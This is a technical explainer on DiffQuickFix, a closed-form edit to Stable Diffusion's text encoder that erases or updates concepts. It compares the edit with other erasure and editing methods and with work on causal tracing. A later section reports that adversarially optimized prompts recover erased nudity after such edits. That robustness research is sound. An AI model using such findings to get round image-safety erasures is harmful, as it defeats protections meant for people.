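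One remedy is to take the vectors from several complete prompts, such as "a house in the style of van gogh" paired with "a house in the style of a painting", and include all the pairs in the sum. This also strengthens the edit, because entering the same pair $n$ times has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $n$. Ten nearly identical pairs at $\lambda = 1$ act much like one pair at $\lambda = 0.1$. Raising $\lambda$ in proportion to the number of pairs keeps the strength the same.

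### Several edits at once

Because the solution sums over pairs, one calculation can make many edits. In Basu and colleagues' experiments, a single edit removed ten concepts: five artists' styles, plus R2D2, Nemo, Snoopy, cats and Grumpy Cat. Another covered 50 artists. An edit with 50 pairs can change the output for at most 50 of the 768 independent input directions, and the output for any vector orthogonal to the 50 source vectors stays the same.

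Each pair behaves as it would alone unless the source vectors overlap, in which case the targets may conflict. The concepts that Basu and colleagues updated include "President of the United States", with Joe Biden as the correct answer, and "Vice President of the United States", with Kamala Harris. Both phrases end in "states" and differ only by the word "Vice". Their vectors are probably similar, so it would be hard for one matrix to map them to very different outputs.

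Pairs can also conflict through their targets. Suppose one pair replaces "Grumpy Cat" with "cat" and another replaces "cat" with "dog". The method computes both target outputs with the original matrix, so "Grumpy Cat" would get the old output for "cat", which the second pair is meant to remove.

A pair can also protect a concept. Setting $v = W'k$ for "Monet" penalizes any change to the output for that phrase. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* uses such terms to preserve chosen concepts while editing others. When protecting "Monet" at $\lambda = 0.1$ in the two-dimensional example, solving for both pairs together gives a different result from applying them one after the other.

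| Edit | "Van Gogh" (1, 0) | "Monet" (0.8, 0.6) | "Painting" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Van Gogh" only | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.07, 1.33) | (0, 1) |
| Replace "Van Gogh" and protect "Monet" together | (0.19, 0.81) | (0.66, 0.74) | (0.84, 0.16) |
| Replace "Van Gogh", then restore "Monet" | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.73, 0.67) | (0.40, 0.60) |

Solving for both together keeps most of the van Gogh edit and brings "Monet" close to its original output of (0.8, 0.6). Restoring "Monet" afterwards undoes most of the van Gogh edit, because that calculation starts from the edited matrix and includes nothing to preserve the earlier change. A user who adds edits over time should therefore keep the list of pairs and solve for all of them again from the original matrix.

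In this example, protection moves the output for "Painting", which was safe before, to (0.84, 0.16), close to the original output for "Van Gogh". In two dimensions, the edit can't change one vector, keep another that overlaps with it, and leave the rest alone. There is more room with 768 dimensions, but each protected phrase uses some of it.

ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues built for GPT, offers broader protection by estimating from a large sample of ordinary text which input directions the model uses most and avoiding changes along them. DiffQuickFix's penalty treats all 768 directions alike, so it protects rarely used directions as strongly as those shared by thousands of phrases. Replacing $I$ in the penalty with a similar estimate would still give a closed-form solution.

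### Why this layer suits the method

The formula works because the output matrix $W$ multiplies $k$ directly, so the squared error is quadratic in $W$ and setting its gradient to zero gives a set of linear equations. An MLP in the text encoder has two matrices with a non-linear function between them, as Arad and colleagues describe. The second matrix could have a similar solution because it comes after that function, but no such formula covers both matrices together.

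Every self-attention layer has a linear output matrix, so linearity alone does not distinguish self-attn-0 from the others. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* notes that the closed-form edit extends to any linear projection. Basu and colleagues applied the edit to the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, but it did not change the images as intended.

What distinguishes self-attn-0 is that its input is so close to the words themselves. For each of the layer's 12 attention heads, the result at position 9 is

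$$k_9^{(\text{head})} = \sum_{j=1}^{9} \alpha_{9j}\, W_{\text{value}}\,\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x_j) + \mathrm{pos}(j)\big)$$

where $\alpha_{9j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$, LN is a normalization step, and the formula leaves out the bias. Joining the results of the 12 heads, with 64 numbers each, gives the 768 numbers of $k$. The vector is thus a mixture of the word and position embeddings up to "gogh". No earlier layer has had the chance to add anything about what the words mean together.

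This makes $k$ fairly predictable, because the rest of the prompt can influence it only through the attention weights and the earlier words in the mixture. In a later layer, the input at "gogh" also contains what all the previous layers added, so it probably varies more between prompts, and a vector taken from one phrase would match fewer of them. This is an inference from the architecture. Comparing the vectors for "gogh" at each layer across a few hundred prompts would test it.

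The disadvantage is that the edit depends on the wording of the prompt. After an edit of "Van Gogh", the prompt "Starry night painting" still evokes the painter, although Basu and colleagues point out that it shares no tokens with his name. In another test, they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced pictures of the Eiffel Tower. The later parts of the model can connect these words to the tower or the painter without any vector that resembles $k$. Basu and colleagues expect that editing several phrases at once would handle such cases, but this requires identifying the phrases in advance.

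They also report that the edit usually withstands paraphrases and misspellings, such as "a house in the style of tormented Dutch artist" and "van gog". The misspelling keeps the word "van", so some overlap would be unsurprising. Neither the description of a tormented artist nor "Starry night painting" shares a token with "Van Gogh", so missing tokens alone cannot explain why the second escaped the edit. Perhaps the unedited model already draws little of van Gogh's style for the description. Pictures from the original model with the same prompts and seeds would show whether the edit made any difference.

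### Why the method does not extend to the traced U-Net layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues cite the large number of causal layers that the trace found in the U-Net, and the non-linearities in them, as reasons for not editing them in closed form. The original paper also warns that editing knowledge spread over so many layers risks interference between them.

The number of layers edited matters because changing one may have little effect if the others still supply the style, while changing all of them would create many more chances of damaging other content.

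The non-linearities only partly explain why the U-Net is harder to edit in closed form. A ResNet layer contains non-linear functions, but each convolution inside it is linear, so a ridge solution exists for any fixed set of inputs and desired outputs. The larger difficulty is probably that the U-Net's inputs are not fixed. In the text encoder, the phrase "Van Gogh" always gives the same $k$, and "Painting" always gives the same $v$. In down-1-resnet-1, the input also depends on the starting noise, the denoising step and the position in the image. The layer works on a 32-by-32 grid, so generating one picture in 50 steps involves 51,200 inputs, all of which change with the seed. A matrix that turns van Gogh's brushwork into plain painting in one picture may therefore not do so in another.

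The key and value matrices in cross-attention don't have this problem because they are linear and take only the text vectors as input. Both *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues edit these matrices in closed form.

### How fast the edit is

Basu and colleagues claim that DiffQuickFix is 1,000 times faster than existing methods that fine-tune the model, but the timings in their own figure give a smaller ratio. They compare it with two such methods, Concept Ablation and Concept Erasure, which generate training pictures with the model itself and then adjust the U-Net's weights by gradient descent.

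| Time for one DiffQuickFix edit | Compared with 6 minutes | Compared with 6.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (figure in the paper) | 360 times faster | 390 times faster |
| 0.6 seconds (Basu's slides) | 600 times faster | 650 times faster |

An edit would have to take between 0.36 and 0.39 seconds to be 1,000 times faster than these methods. The phrase "under a second" in the paper's text is consistent with that, but both published timings are longer and better support a speedup of several hundred times.

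Solving the equations for a 768-by-768 matrix takes about 1.2 billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor can complete in a fraction of a second. Much of the measured time may therefore go to other work, such as running the phrases through the encoder.

The speed advantage grows with the number of concepts, because most of the computation hardly depends on how many pairs of phrases enter the sums. Fine-tuning the model for 50 artists one at a time, at 6 minutes each, would take 5 hours. DiffQuickFix needs 50 pairs of phrases but solves the equations only once. If that took 1 second in total, it would be 18,000 times faster. Basu and colleagues do not report a time for their edit of 50 artists, so this figure is an estimate.

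When editing a single concept, the difference between a 390-fold and a 1,000-fold speedup hardly matters in practice, because testing the edited model on a few hundred prompts takes far longer than the edit.

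## Checking what the edit changes and what it leaves

An edit that removes van Gogh's style should work on every prompt for that style and leave the images from all other prompts unchanged. Basu and colleagues checked DiffQuickFix mainly with CLIPScore. A second group has since tested it with an image classifier and on a broader kind of concept, and found less uniform results.

### Whether the target disappears or changes

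To test removals, Basu and colleagues scored how well the edited model's pictures matched the name of the removed concept, so a lower score counts as success. Their edit to remove 50 artists lowered the average score from 0.29 to 0.21.

An average over 50 artists can hide failures. If 40 artists fell to 0.19 and ten stayed at 0.29, the average would still be 0.21. The result also lacks a baseline, because any landscape painting has some similarity to a painter's name. The experimenter could get one by generating landscapes with the original model, with no artist in the prompt, and scoring them against the same 50 names. If those also average about 0.21, the edit removed nearly everything the score can measure.

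Removing ten concepts in one edit gave scores similar to those from ten single edits, and lower than the unedited model's. In the sample pictures, prompts for R2D2 produce generic robots. Most of the ten concepts have little in common, so this is a mild test of whether simultaneous edits interfere with each other. An edit covering fifty painters is a harder test, but the paper doesn't compare it with single edits.

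The test of factual updates is better because it uses two scores. Similarity to the outdated answer, such as Donald Trump as president of the United States, fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Similarity to the intended answer, Joe Biden in this 2023 experiment, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The outdated answer therefore scored 0.06 higher than the intended one before the edit and 0.06 lower after it. The initial 0.22 is also a rough floor, since it is how pictures of the wrong person scored against the intended answer. The final score of 0.23 against the outdated answer is close to that floor, which suggests that little of the old likeness remains.

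Basu and colleagues tested five facts but don't report a separate score for each. For two of them, the original model had no single outdated answer. It drew a mixture of US politicians for the vice president and a random English cricketer for the captain of England's Test cricket team. Separate scores would show how well the edit handled these two facts, and also how well it handled "President of the United States" and "Vice President of the United States", whose source vectors probably overlap.

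### Why a low CLIPScore can mean a damaged picture

If the edited model receives "a house in the style of van gogh", a plain painting of a house would score low against "van gogh", but so would a painting of a boat or grey noise. The score measures only how closely the picture resembles the removed concept, so it doesn't show whether the picture still matches the rest of the prompt.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) give an example of this problem in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. They used DiffQuickFix to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, and compared it with a variant that trains the encoder's first block to give random outputs for the target words. They tested all the models on prompts that tend to produce nudity and on 1,000 ordinary captions from MS-COCO.

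| Model | Pictures containing nudity | CLIPScore on ordinary captions | LPIPS on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.81% | 0.310 | – |
| DiffQuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 | 0.34 |
| Variant with random outputs | 0.75% | 0.187 | 0.60 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, here presumably the pictures that the edited and unedited models produce for the same caption. The variant's pictures barely match ordinary captions. It removes the most nudity of the three, but a model that can no longer draw people properly will produce few nude pictures.

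A better test of a style edit would score each picture against "a painting of a house" as well as "van gogh". A clean removal lowers the "van gogh" score and keeps the other high. The test can also compare each picture with the one the original model makes for "a painting of a house" from the same starting noise. That picture is close to the intended result because DiffQuickFix replaces "Van Gogh" with "Painting".

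Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about erasure metrics. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), which presents another fast edit of the text encoder, calls the metrics in earlier research inadequate. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with separate tests for removing NSFW content and preserving unrelated concepts.

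### Nearby concepts

Basu and colleagues removed one of their ten concepts at a time and scored how well pictures of the other nine matched their captions. They report that these scores were essentially unchanged, and their sample pictures show that a model without van Gogh's style can still imitate Monet's.

This is encouraging, but the test is not very sensitive. Only four of the nine other concepts checked after the van Gogh edit are artists. The other five are animals and film or cartoon characters, whose scores are unlikely to fall. If Monet's score alone fell by 0.09, the average of the nine would fall by only 0.01. The test also covers only single edits. After 50 artists are removed, a painter who is not on the list, such as Georges Seurat, would be worth checking.

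Testing concepts close to the erased one is more revealing. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that with one recent erasure method, removing "car" leaves "red car" intact, while removing "red car" affects "red bus". It argues that existing metrics miss such side effects. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduces the EraseBench benchmark and also finds shortcomings in the reliability of current methods.

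DiffQuickFix's formula gives a reason to expect damage of the "red bus" kind, because phrases that share words are likely to have overlapping vectors. "A delivery van" would be a useful test prompt for the van Gogh edit because it shares a token with the painter's name but has nothing to do with his style.

### Ordinary prompts, and a comparison with LocoEdit

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tested edited models on 320 generic prompts, which place each of 80 everyday objects in four locations. They compared DiffQuickFix with their own *LocoEdit*, which applies a similar closed-form solution to the key and value matrices of the few U-Net cross-attention layers that LocoGen selects. The table gives average CLIPScores, multiplied by 100.

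| Model | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

DiffQuickFix lowers the score by 0.43 points after a style edit and 0.72 after an object edit. Both drops are small compared with the 8-point fall when the 50 artists' styles disappeared. LocoEdit lowers the score by only 0.05 points after a style edit, but by 0.64 after an object edit, nearly as much as DiffQuickFix. The paper gives no error bars, so the 0.08-point difference between the methods on object edits may be due to chance.

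Some loss after an object edit could be intended, because the generic prompts may include the removed object. If the edit removed cats, for example, four of the 320 prompts would be affected. Even an 8-point drop on those four would lower the average by 0.1, so most of the loss must have another cause.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues judge LocoEdit comparable to existing methods at removing styles, better than DiffQuickFix at updating facts, and slightly worse at removing objects. LocoEdit is the better choice for styles because it removes them about as well and changes images from generic prompts less. The researchers also applied DiffQuickFix to Stable Diffusion v2.1, where it failed on some factual edits that LocoEdit handled better.

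The LocoEdit paper attributes the weaker result on objects to the method changing some of an object's characteristics instead of replacing the whole object, which is enough to remove its trademarked features. This may be right, but CLIPScore can't confirm it. A picture that still scores fairly high against "snoopy" could show an ordinary white dog or a slightly altered Snoopy. Asking people to name the character would show whether it is still recognizable.

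### An independent test with a classifier

Lee and colleagues also tested DiffQuickFix on *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that replaces CLIPScore with a trained classifier. The benchmark starts from a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 labelled styles. After each edit, the classifier identifies the style and the object in the new pictures.

The table compares DiffQuickFix with the closed-form U-Net edit from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* and with the two fine-tuning methods that Basu and colleagues used as baselines. "Removed" is the share of pictures for the target prompts that the classifier does not assign to the target. "Others kept" is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining styles or objects.

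| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | 96.40% | 93.91% | 94.00% | 98.37% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 98.40% | 60.22% | 94.31% | 39.35% |
| Concept Erasure | 98.58% | 80.97% | 92.15% | 55.78% |
| Concept Ablation | 60.82% | 96.01% | 46.67% | 90.11% |

DiffQuickFix is the only one of the four methods to score above 90% in every column. This is probably the best evidence in its favour, because it comes from a different research group and doesn't use CLIP for scoring. Lee and colleagues ran DiffQuickFix themselves but took the other three methods' results from the benchmark, so small differences in setup may affect the comparison. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points or more.

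The "removed" figure has the same weakness as a low CLIPScore, since a ruined picture also counts as one without the target. The high scores for other styles and objects show that the edit did not damage the model as a whole, but they don't rule out poor pictures for the target prompts. The benchmark also uses a single template that names the style and the object directly, which favors an edit that depends on the prompt's wording.

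DiffQuickFix did worse when Lee and colleagues used it to remove nudity and tested the edited model on 10,000 MS-COCO captions. The average CLIPScore fell from 0.315 to 0.289, whereas Unified Concept Editing lowered it to 0.306. The drop for DiffQuickFix is 2.6 points on the scale used for the generic prompts, several times the loss after a style or object edit.

They suggest that nudity is a more abstract concept than a style or an object, because it emerges from cues such as posture and exposed skin. The source phrases may also matter. Lee and colleagues defined nudity with a list of words including "bare" and "exposed". If they gave DiffQuickFix the same list, the edit would also have altered the vectors for bare trees and exposed brick.

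The two edits rank the other way round on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. Lower values are better, and DiffQuickFix had an FID of 6.96, compared with 9.77 for Unified Concept Editing. FID is calculated without the prompts, so DiffQuickFix may still produce normal-looking pictures that match their captions less well.

### Rewording the prompt

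The van Gogh edit still works for most of the rewordings that Basu and colleagues tried, including "Dutch artist with one ear", but it fails for "Starry night painting". Similarly, the edit that replaces the Eiffel Tower does not remove the tower from scenes of Paris.

Both failures fit the edit's dependence on wording, since neither "Starry night" nor "Paris" shares a word with the source phrase.

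One of the test prompts for the ten-concept edit was "The starry night painting in the style of Van Gogh". Basu and colleagues report that the edited model could not produce his style for this prompt, although it contains the same words that still produced the style after the single edit. Because of causal attention, the vectors at "starry night painting" contain no information about the name that follows. If the two edits behave alike, the style must disappear because of the vectors at later positions, such as those at "gogh" and the end marker. Running both prompts through the same edited model would test this.

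Adding source phrases could fix the van Gogh example by pairing "Starry night" with "Night painting". The Paris example is harder to fix because no obvious replacement for "Paris" keeps the streets and the river but leaves out the tower.

These examples come from a handful of pictures, so they don't give a success rate. A fuller test would start with several hundred indirect descriptions, run them through the original model, and keep only those that produce van Gogh's style, because the others can't show whether the edit removes it.

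### What the U-Net can still draw

DiffQuickFix leaves every weight in the U-Net unchanged, so it mainly breaks the connection between a phrase and a picture that the U-Net can still generate. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that other inputs may therefore still produce a removed concept, and that further training of the text encoder could reintroduce it.

Lee and colleagues tested edited models with prompts optimized to recover nudity from each one. Nudity appeared in 53.52% of cases after DiffQuickFix and 35.21% after Unified Concept Editing, compared with 78.17% for the unedited model. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) likewise concludes that closed-form edits do not generalize to concealed or adversarial prompts.

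Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that editing the text encoder removes a concept more robustly than editing the U-Net. Their method, *AdvUnlearn*, repeatedly searches for prompts that recover the concept and trains the model to resist them. An added loss term penalizes changes on ordinary prompts. They tested the method by removing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

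| Method | Part trained | Nudity recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| Concept Erasure | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Concept Erasure | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Training the text encoder with plain Concept Erasure almost eliminates recovery, but its FID of 59.10 shows that it also badly damages other pictures. AdvUnlearn allows more recovery and keeps picture quality close to the original. (These FIDs are not comparable with Lee and colleagues', who used different prompts and probably different reference pictures.)

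AdvUnlearn trains the encoder by gradient descent, so its success does not carry over to DiffQuickFix. Lee and colleagues' method, HiRM, allows a closer comparison because it also changes only the encoder's first block. It trains all of that block's weights so that the *final* block's output for the target words moves towards a chosen replacement. The better of its two versions reduced recovery to 19.01% and scored 0.306 on the 10,000 ordinary captions, compared with 53.52% and 0.289 for DiffQuickFix. DiffQuickFix's weaknesses on nudity therefore come at least partly from what it changes within the first block and how it does so, not just from editing so early in the encoder.

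Editing both networks is another option. Lee and colleagues combined their encoder edit for nudity with SPEED, a U-Net edit that removes 50 celebrities. The combined model kept most of the resistance to nudity prompts, and only 3.64% of pictures of the removed celebrities were recognizable, almost the same as with SPEED alone. But accuracy on celebrities who should have remained fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. Combining DiffQuickFix with LocoEdit on one concept, such as van Gogh's style, would show whether the U-Net edit removes the style for prompts like "Starry night painting", and how much it degrades images in Monet's style.

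## Whether a successful edit shows where a concept is stored

Basu and colleagues use DiffQuickFix both to edit the model and to check the causal trace. If the text encoder stores a concept in self-attn-0, an edit should work there and fail at other layers, and that is what they found. But other teams have changed concepts in the same model by editing layers that tracing did not identify as causal. In language models, the layers where tracing locates a fact are almost unrelated to the layers where an edit succeeds.

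### The same edit at 12 layers

Basu and colleagues applied the DiffQuickFix formula to the output matrix of each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers in turn. At each layer they removed styles and objects, updated facts, and averaged the results. Only the edits at layer 0 lowered the CLIPScore against the original concept. The sample pictures from edits at layers 1 to 11 resemble the unedited model's.

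Basu and colleagues kept the model, the formula and the size of the matrix the same and changed only the layer, which is a stronger test than many localization studies offer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a team that edits only the layer it has localized can't tell whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere. If the edit could work at only one of the 12 layers, and the trace were unrelated to which one, the two would agree by chance one time in 12. The comparison supports Basu and colleagues' practical conclusion that anyone using this edit should first find the causal layer.

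The test leaves out all 12 of the encoder's MLPs, though, and applies a single edit rule to one layer at a time. If layers 1 to 11 each contribute a little of the style, changing one of them would hardly affect the picture, but changing all 11 together might remove the style.

The edit may also have been stronger at some layers than at others, because its strength depends on the size of $\lVert k\rVert^2$ relative to $\lambda$. Basu and colleagues report neither quantity for any layer, so one value of $\lambda$ may have suited layer 0 but been far too large for some other layers.

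A source vector taken from the phrase alone may also match full prompts less well in later layers. A fairer comparison would tune $\lambda$ for each layer and average the source vector over several prompts.

### Edits that work at other sites

ReFACT, which edits one MLP in the encoder, gives the most direct evidence against a special role for self-attn-0. It optimizes the MLP's output to draw the encoder's summary of the prompt towards the target and keep it away from the old answer and unrelated captions. It then writes this output into the MLP's second matrix with a closed-form update like ROME's. The key is the average vector at the last subject token over several prompts.

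The edit worked in the MLP of every block from 0 to 10 on the two validation sets used to choose a layer. It succeeded in 91% to 99% of cases for default assumptions, such as the colour of roses, and in at least 99.6% for roles and appearances. Even the MLP in block 0, which failed the trace, reached 92.5% and 100%. Blocks 9 and 7 were chosen on the two sets, respectively, for the best balance between carrying over to related prompts and leaving unrelated ones unchanged. The differences between blocks were modest, with the combined score ranging from 0.76 to 0.82 on one set and from 0.88 to 0.96 on the other, which contains only ten edits.

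An edit counts as successful here if the picture's CLIP similarity to the new answer is higher than to the old one, so a partial change can pass. An edit that did nothing would almost always fail, since pictures from the unedited model passed in only 4% and 1% of cases on the corresponding test sets.

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to several MLPs and many concepts at once. Its method, EMCID, also optimizes a new value for each concept, but it aims to make both the encoder's end-marker vector and the U-Net's predicted noise match those for the target prompt. It then uses a closed-form solution to write all the values into the MLPs, from the earliest block to the latest.

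Xiong and colleagues chose MLPs because earlier work on language models had linked them to facts. They then tried every range of blocks on 100 simultaneous edits in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and blocks 0 to 10 worked best. Editing fewer blocks spared other concepts but made the edits less effective.

To erase artists' styles, they needed to edit only the MLPs in blocks 7 to 10, and they report erasing up to 1,000 styles with a negligible loss on ordinary captions. The edit leaves self-attn-0 unchanged, and causal tracing did not identify any of the four edited MLPs as causal.

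They also tested 140 names that the model misunderstands, mapping each to a more common name for the same thing, such as "snowbird" to "junco". An image classifier's average confidence in the right class rose by 0.57 on simple prompts and by 0.35 on varied ones. As a noticeable side effect, its confidence for unedited classes fell by 0.14.

Neither team edited the MLP in the last block. Xiong and colleagues explain that editing it would disable the part of their optimization that uses the end marker. No attention layer follows that MLP, so a change at the subject token can't reach the end marker.

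*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, which edits the U-Net. TIME changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention so that, for example, "a pack of roses" produces what "a pack of blue roses" used to produce. Arad and colleagues count 1.95% of the model's parameters as changed, which is about the size of these matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers. In their tests, TIME succeeded in 83.23% of edits to default assumptions and 52.18% of edits to roles and appearances, compared with 98.19% and 93.38% for ReFACT. The second comparison is less fair to TIME because they had to adapt it to edits whose source and target share no words.

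*Unified Concept Editing* generalizes TIME, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes. Its objective has three terms, which *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes. The first replaces each target concept $c_i$ with a guide concept $c_i^*$, the second preserves other concepts $c_j$, and the third limits the overall change and guarantees that the solution exists. With $W^o$ for the original key or value matrix, the objective has the form

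$$\sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i-W^oc_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W^oc_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W^o\rVert^2$$

Without the preservation term, this is the DiffQuickFix objective applied at a different site. The same rule therefore works in U-Net cross-attention, although Basu and colleagues judged most of those layers causally unimportant. But when Xiong and colleagues used it there to edit the 140 misunderstood names, the classifier's confidence fell slightly and CLIPScore on ordinary captions dropped from 26.62 to 12.71. With EMCID, CLIPScore was 26.24.

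| Method | Weights it changes | How its developers chose the site | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | Output matrix of self-attn-0 | Causal trace | The only one of 12 self-attention layers where this edit worked |
| ReFACT | Second matrix of one encoder MLP, in block 7 or 9 | Search over blocks 0 to 10 | 93% to 98% of edits succeeded |
| EMCID | Second matrices of encoder MLPs in blocks 0 to 10, or 7 to 10 for styles | Evidence from language models, then a search over ranges | Up to 1,000 styles erased |
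| TIME | Key and value matrices in U-Net cross-attention | The layers link words to image features | 52% to 83% of edits succeeded |
| Unified Concept Editing | Key and value matrices in U-Net cross-attention | The same link, and a linear projection | Image quality drops sharply beyond about 100 edits |

The success rates come from different tasks and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. However, they show that a successful edit at one site doesn't rule out a successful edit at another.

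### Tracing and editing in language models

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could already complete, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" (Spain). For each fact, they ran a causal trace over the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They also used ROME to write in a false answer, such as Sweden, at each of nine layers, one at a time.

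They measured each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{Sweden})-P_{\text{original}}(\text{Sweden})}{1-P_{\text{original}}(\text{Sweden})}$$

The tracing effect was the share of the right answer's lost probability that restoration recovered. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, the standard layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

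Hase and colleagues then compared how much of the variation in rewrite scores the layer, the tracing effect, or both could explain. They repeated this for several editing tasks and methods, four of which appear below. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation is explained.

| Task and method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in a false fact, with ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
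| Erase a known fact, with ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Erase a known fact, by fine-tuning five layers | 0.698 | 0.025 | 0.700 |
| Force out the right answer when noise hides the subject, by fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The last row shows the largest contribution from tracing in any combination tested, 3.2 percentage points. Its task is also the most like tracing, since both involve recovering the right answer from a noised subject. The general result held for a second language model, a second dataset, and a localization method that sets activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME.

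The result may be partly due to how little variation was left for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 0.947 in the first row probably reflects mainly the gap between the last layer and the rest. But tracing also added little when there was more variation left to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored the same edits on paraphrased prompts, the layer alone explained only 0.279 of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 0.303.

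Another reply is that the findings of Meng and colleagues and of Hase and colleagues can both be true. Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts, and both tracing and editing pointed to early and middle MLPs. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. A layer may be a good default for every fact even when tracing a particular one doesn't help to edit it. Basu and colleagues' comparison is also an average, taken over concepts, so it can't show whether tracing one concept helps to edit it.

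Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, which is also a better place for ROME to edit than other tokens. They warn that their conclusions may not extend to larger models, other kinds of knowledge or other editing methods. They hypothesize that the mismatch arises because an edit at one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They acknowledge, as a difficulty for this hypothesis, that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

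### A counterexample, or a product of one edit rule

Layer 0, which passed the causal trace, was also the only self-attention layer where the edit worked. This agreement appears to be a counterexample to Hase and colleagues, but the successful MLP edits suggest that it depends on the edit rule. DiffQuickFix and causal tracing make nearly the same kind of change.

Both replace a layer's ordinary output for one phrase with its ordinary output for another. Tracing inserts the output for "van gogh" into a run whose subject is noise. DiffQuickFix inserts an output close to the one for "painting" into a run whose subject is van Gogh. At the last subject token, the stream after self-attention layer $l$ is roughly

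$$\text{restored run:}\;\; \tilde h+a^{(l)}_{\text{van gogh}} \qquad\qquad \text{edited run:}\;\; h+a^{(l)}_{\text{painting}}$$

where $\tilde h$ and $h$ are what arrives at the layer with a noised and an intact name. If a later layer's ordinary output has little influence on the picture, both interventions will fail there. ReFACT and EMCID avoid this restriction because their optimized outputs can outweigh what the residual stream already contains about the old concept.

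Despite the resemblance, the edit provides evidence that the trace did not. It removes self-attn-0's usual output for the name from an otherwise intact run, so it comes close to testing whether the model needs that output to draw the concept. The edit's success suggests that it does. The evidence is indirect, since the edited matrix acts at all 77 token positions and the edit adds "painting" as well as removing "van gogh".

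The published work also leaves open whether the rule or the kind of layer makes the difference. The two kinds of edit have not been tried on the same weights:

| Edit rule | Self-attention output matrices | Second matrices of the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output for another phrase (DiffQuickFix) | Works only in block 0 | No result reported |
| Optimized output (ReFACT) | No result reported | Works in blocks 0 to 10 |

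MLPs may be easier to edit than self-attention layers under any editing rule. If so, the optimized edit would also fail in self-attention layers 1 to 11, and the layer-0 result would be stronger evidence about attention than about the choice of target. On current evidence, the editing rule is the more likely explanation, because a freely chosen output is a much stronger intervention than an ordinary one. Either way, an edit can succeed in parts of the encoder other than the one tracing identified.

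### Carrying, intervening and storing

Inferring from a successful edit that a layer stores a concept conflates three claims: that the layer's activations carry information about the concept, that the layer is a good place to intervene, and that its weights store the concept. Hase and colleagues separate the first two, arguing that tracing and editing answer different questions. Showing that the weights store the concept requires separate evidence.

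Restoration shows that the output of self-attn-0 can carry enough information for the rest of the model to identify van Gogh. ReFACT and EMCID provide little evidence about this, because they make layers produce outputs that they do not ordinarily produce.

The relevant evidence for *intervening* comes from comparing edits, including their side effects. Self-attn-0 does well in these comparisons, especially in the independent classifier test, but editing encoder MLPs or U-Net cross-attention can also work. The best site depends on the task, the edit rule and the number of concepts, and no published test compares all these sites under the same conditions.

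The claim about *storage* has the weakest support, although Basu and colleagues use the term throughout. An edit may only break the link between a phrase and an image that the model can still generate. Optimized prompts recovered nudity after DiffQuickFix had removed it, which suggests that its edit did only this. A failure of EMCID, which edits different layers, fits the same explanation. Erasing "Vincent van Gogh" did not erase *The Starry Night*, so Xiong and colleagues had to edit the painting's title as well.

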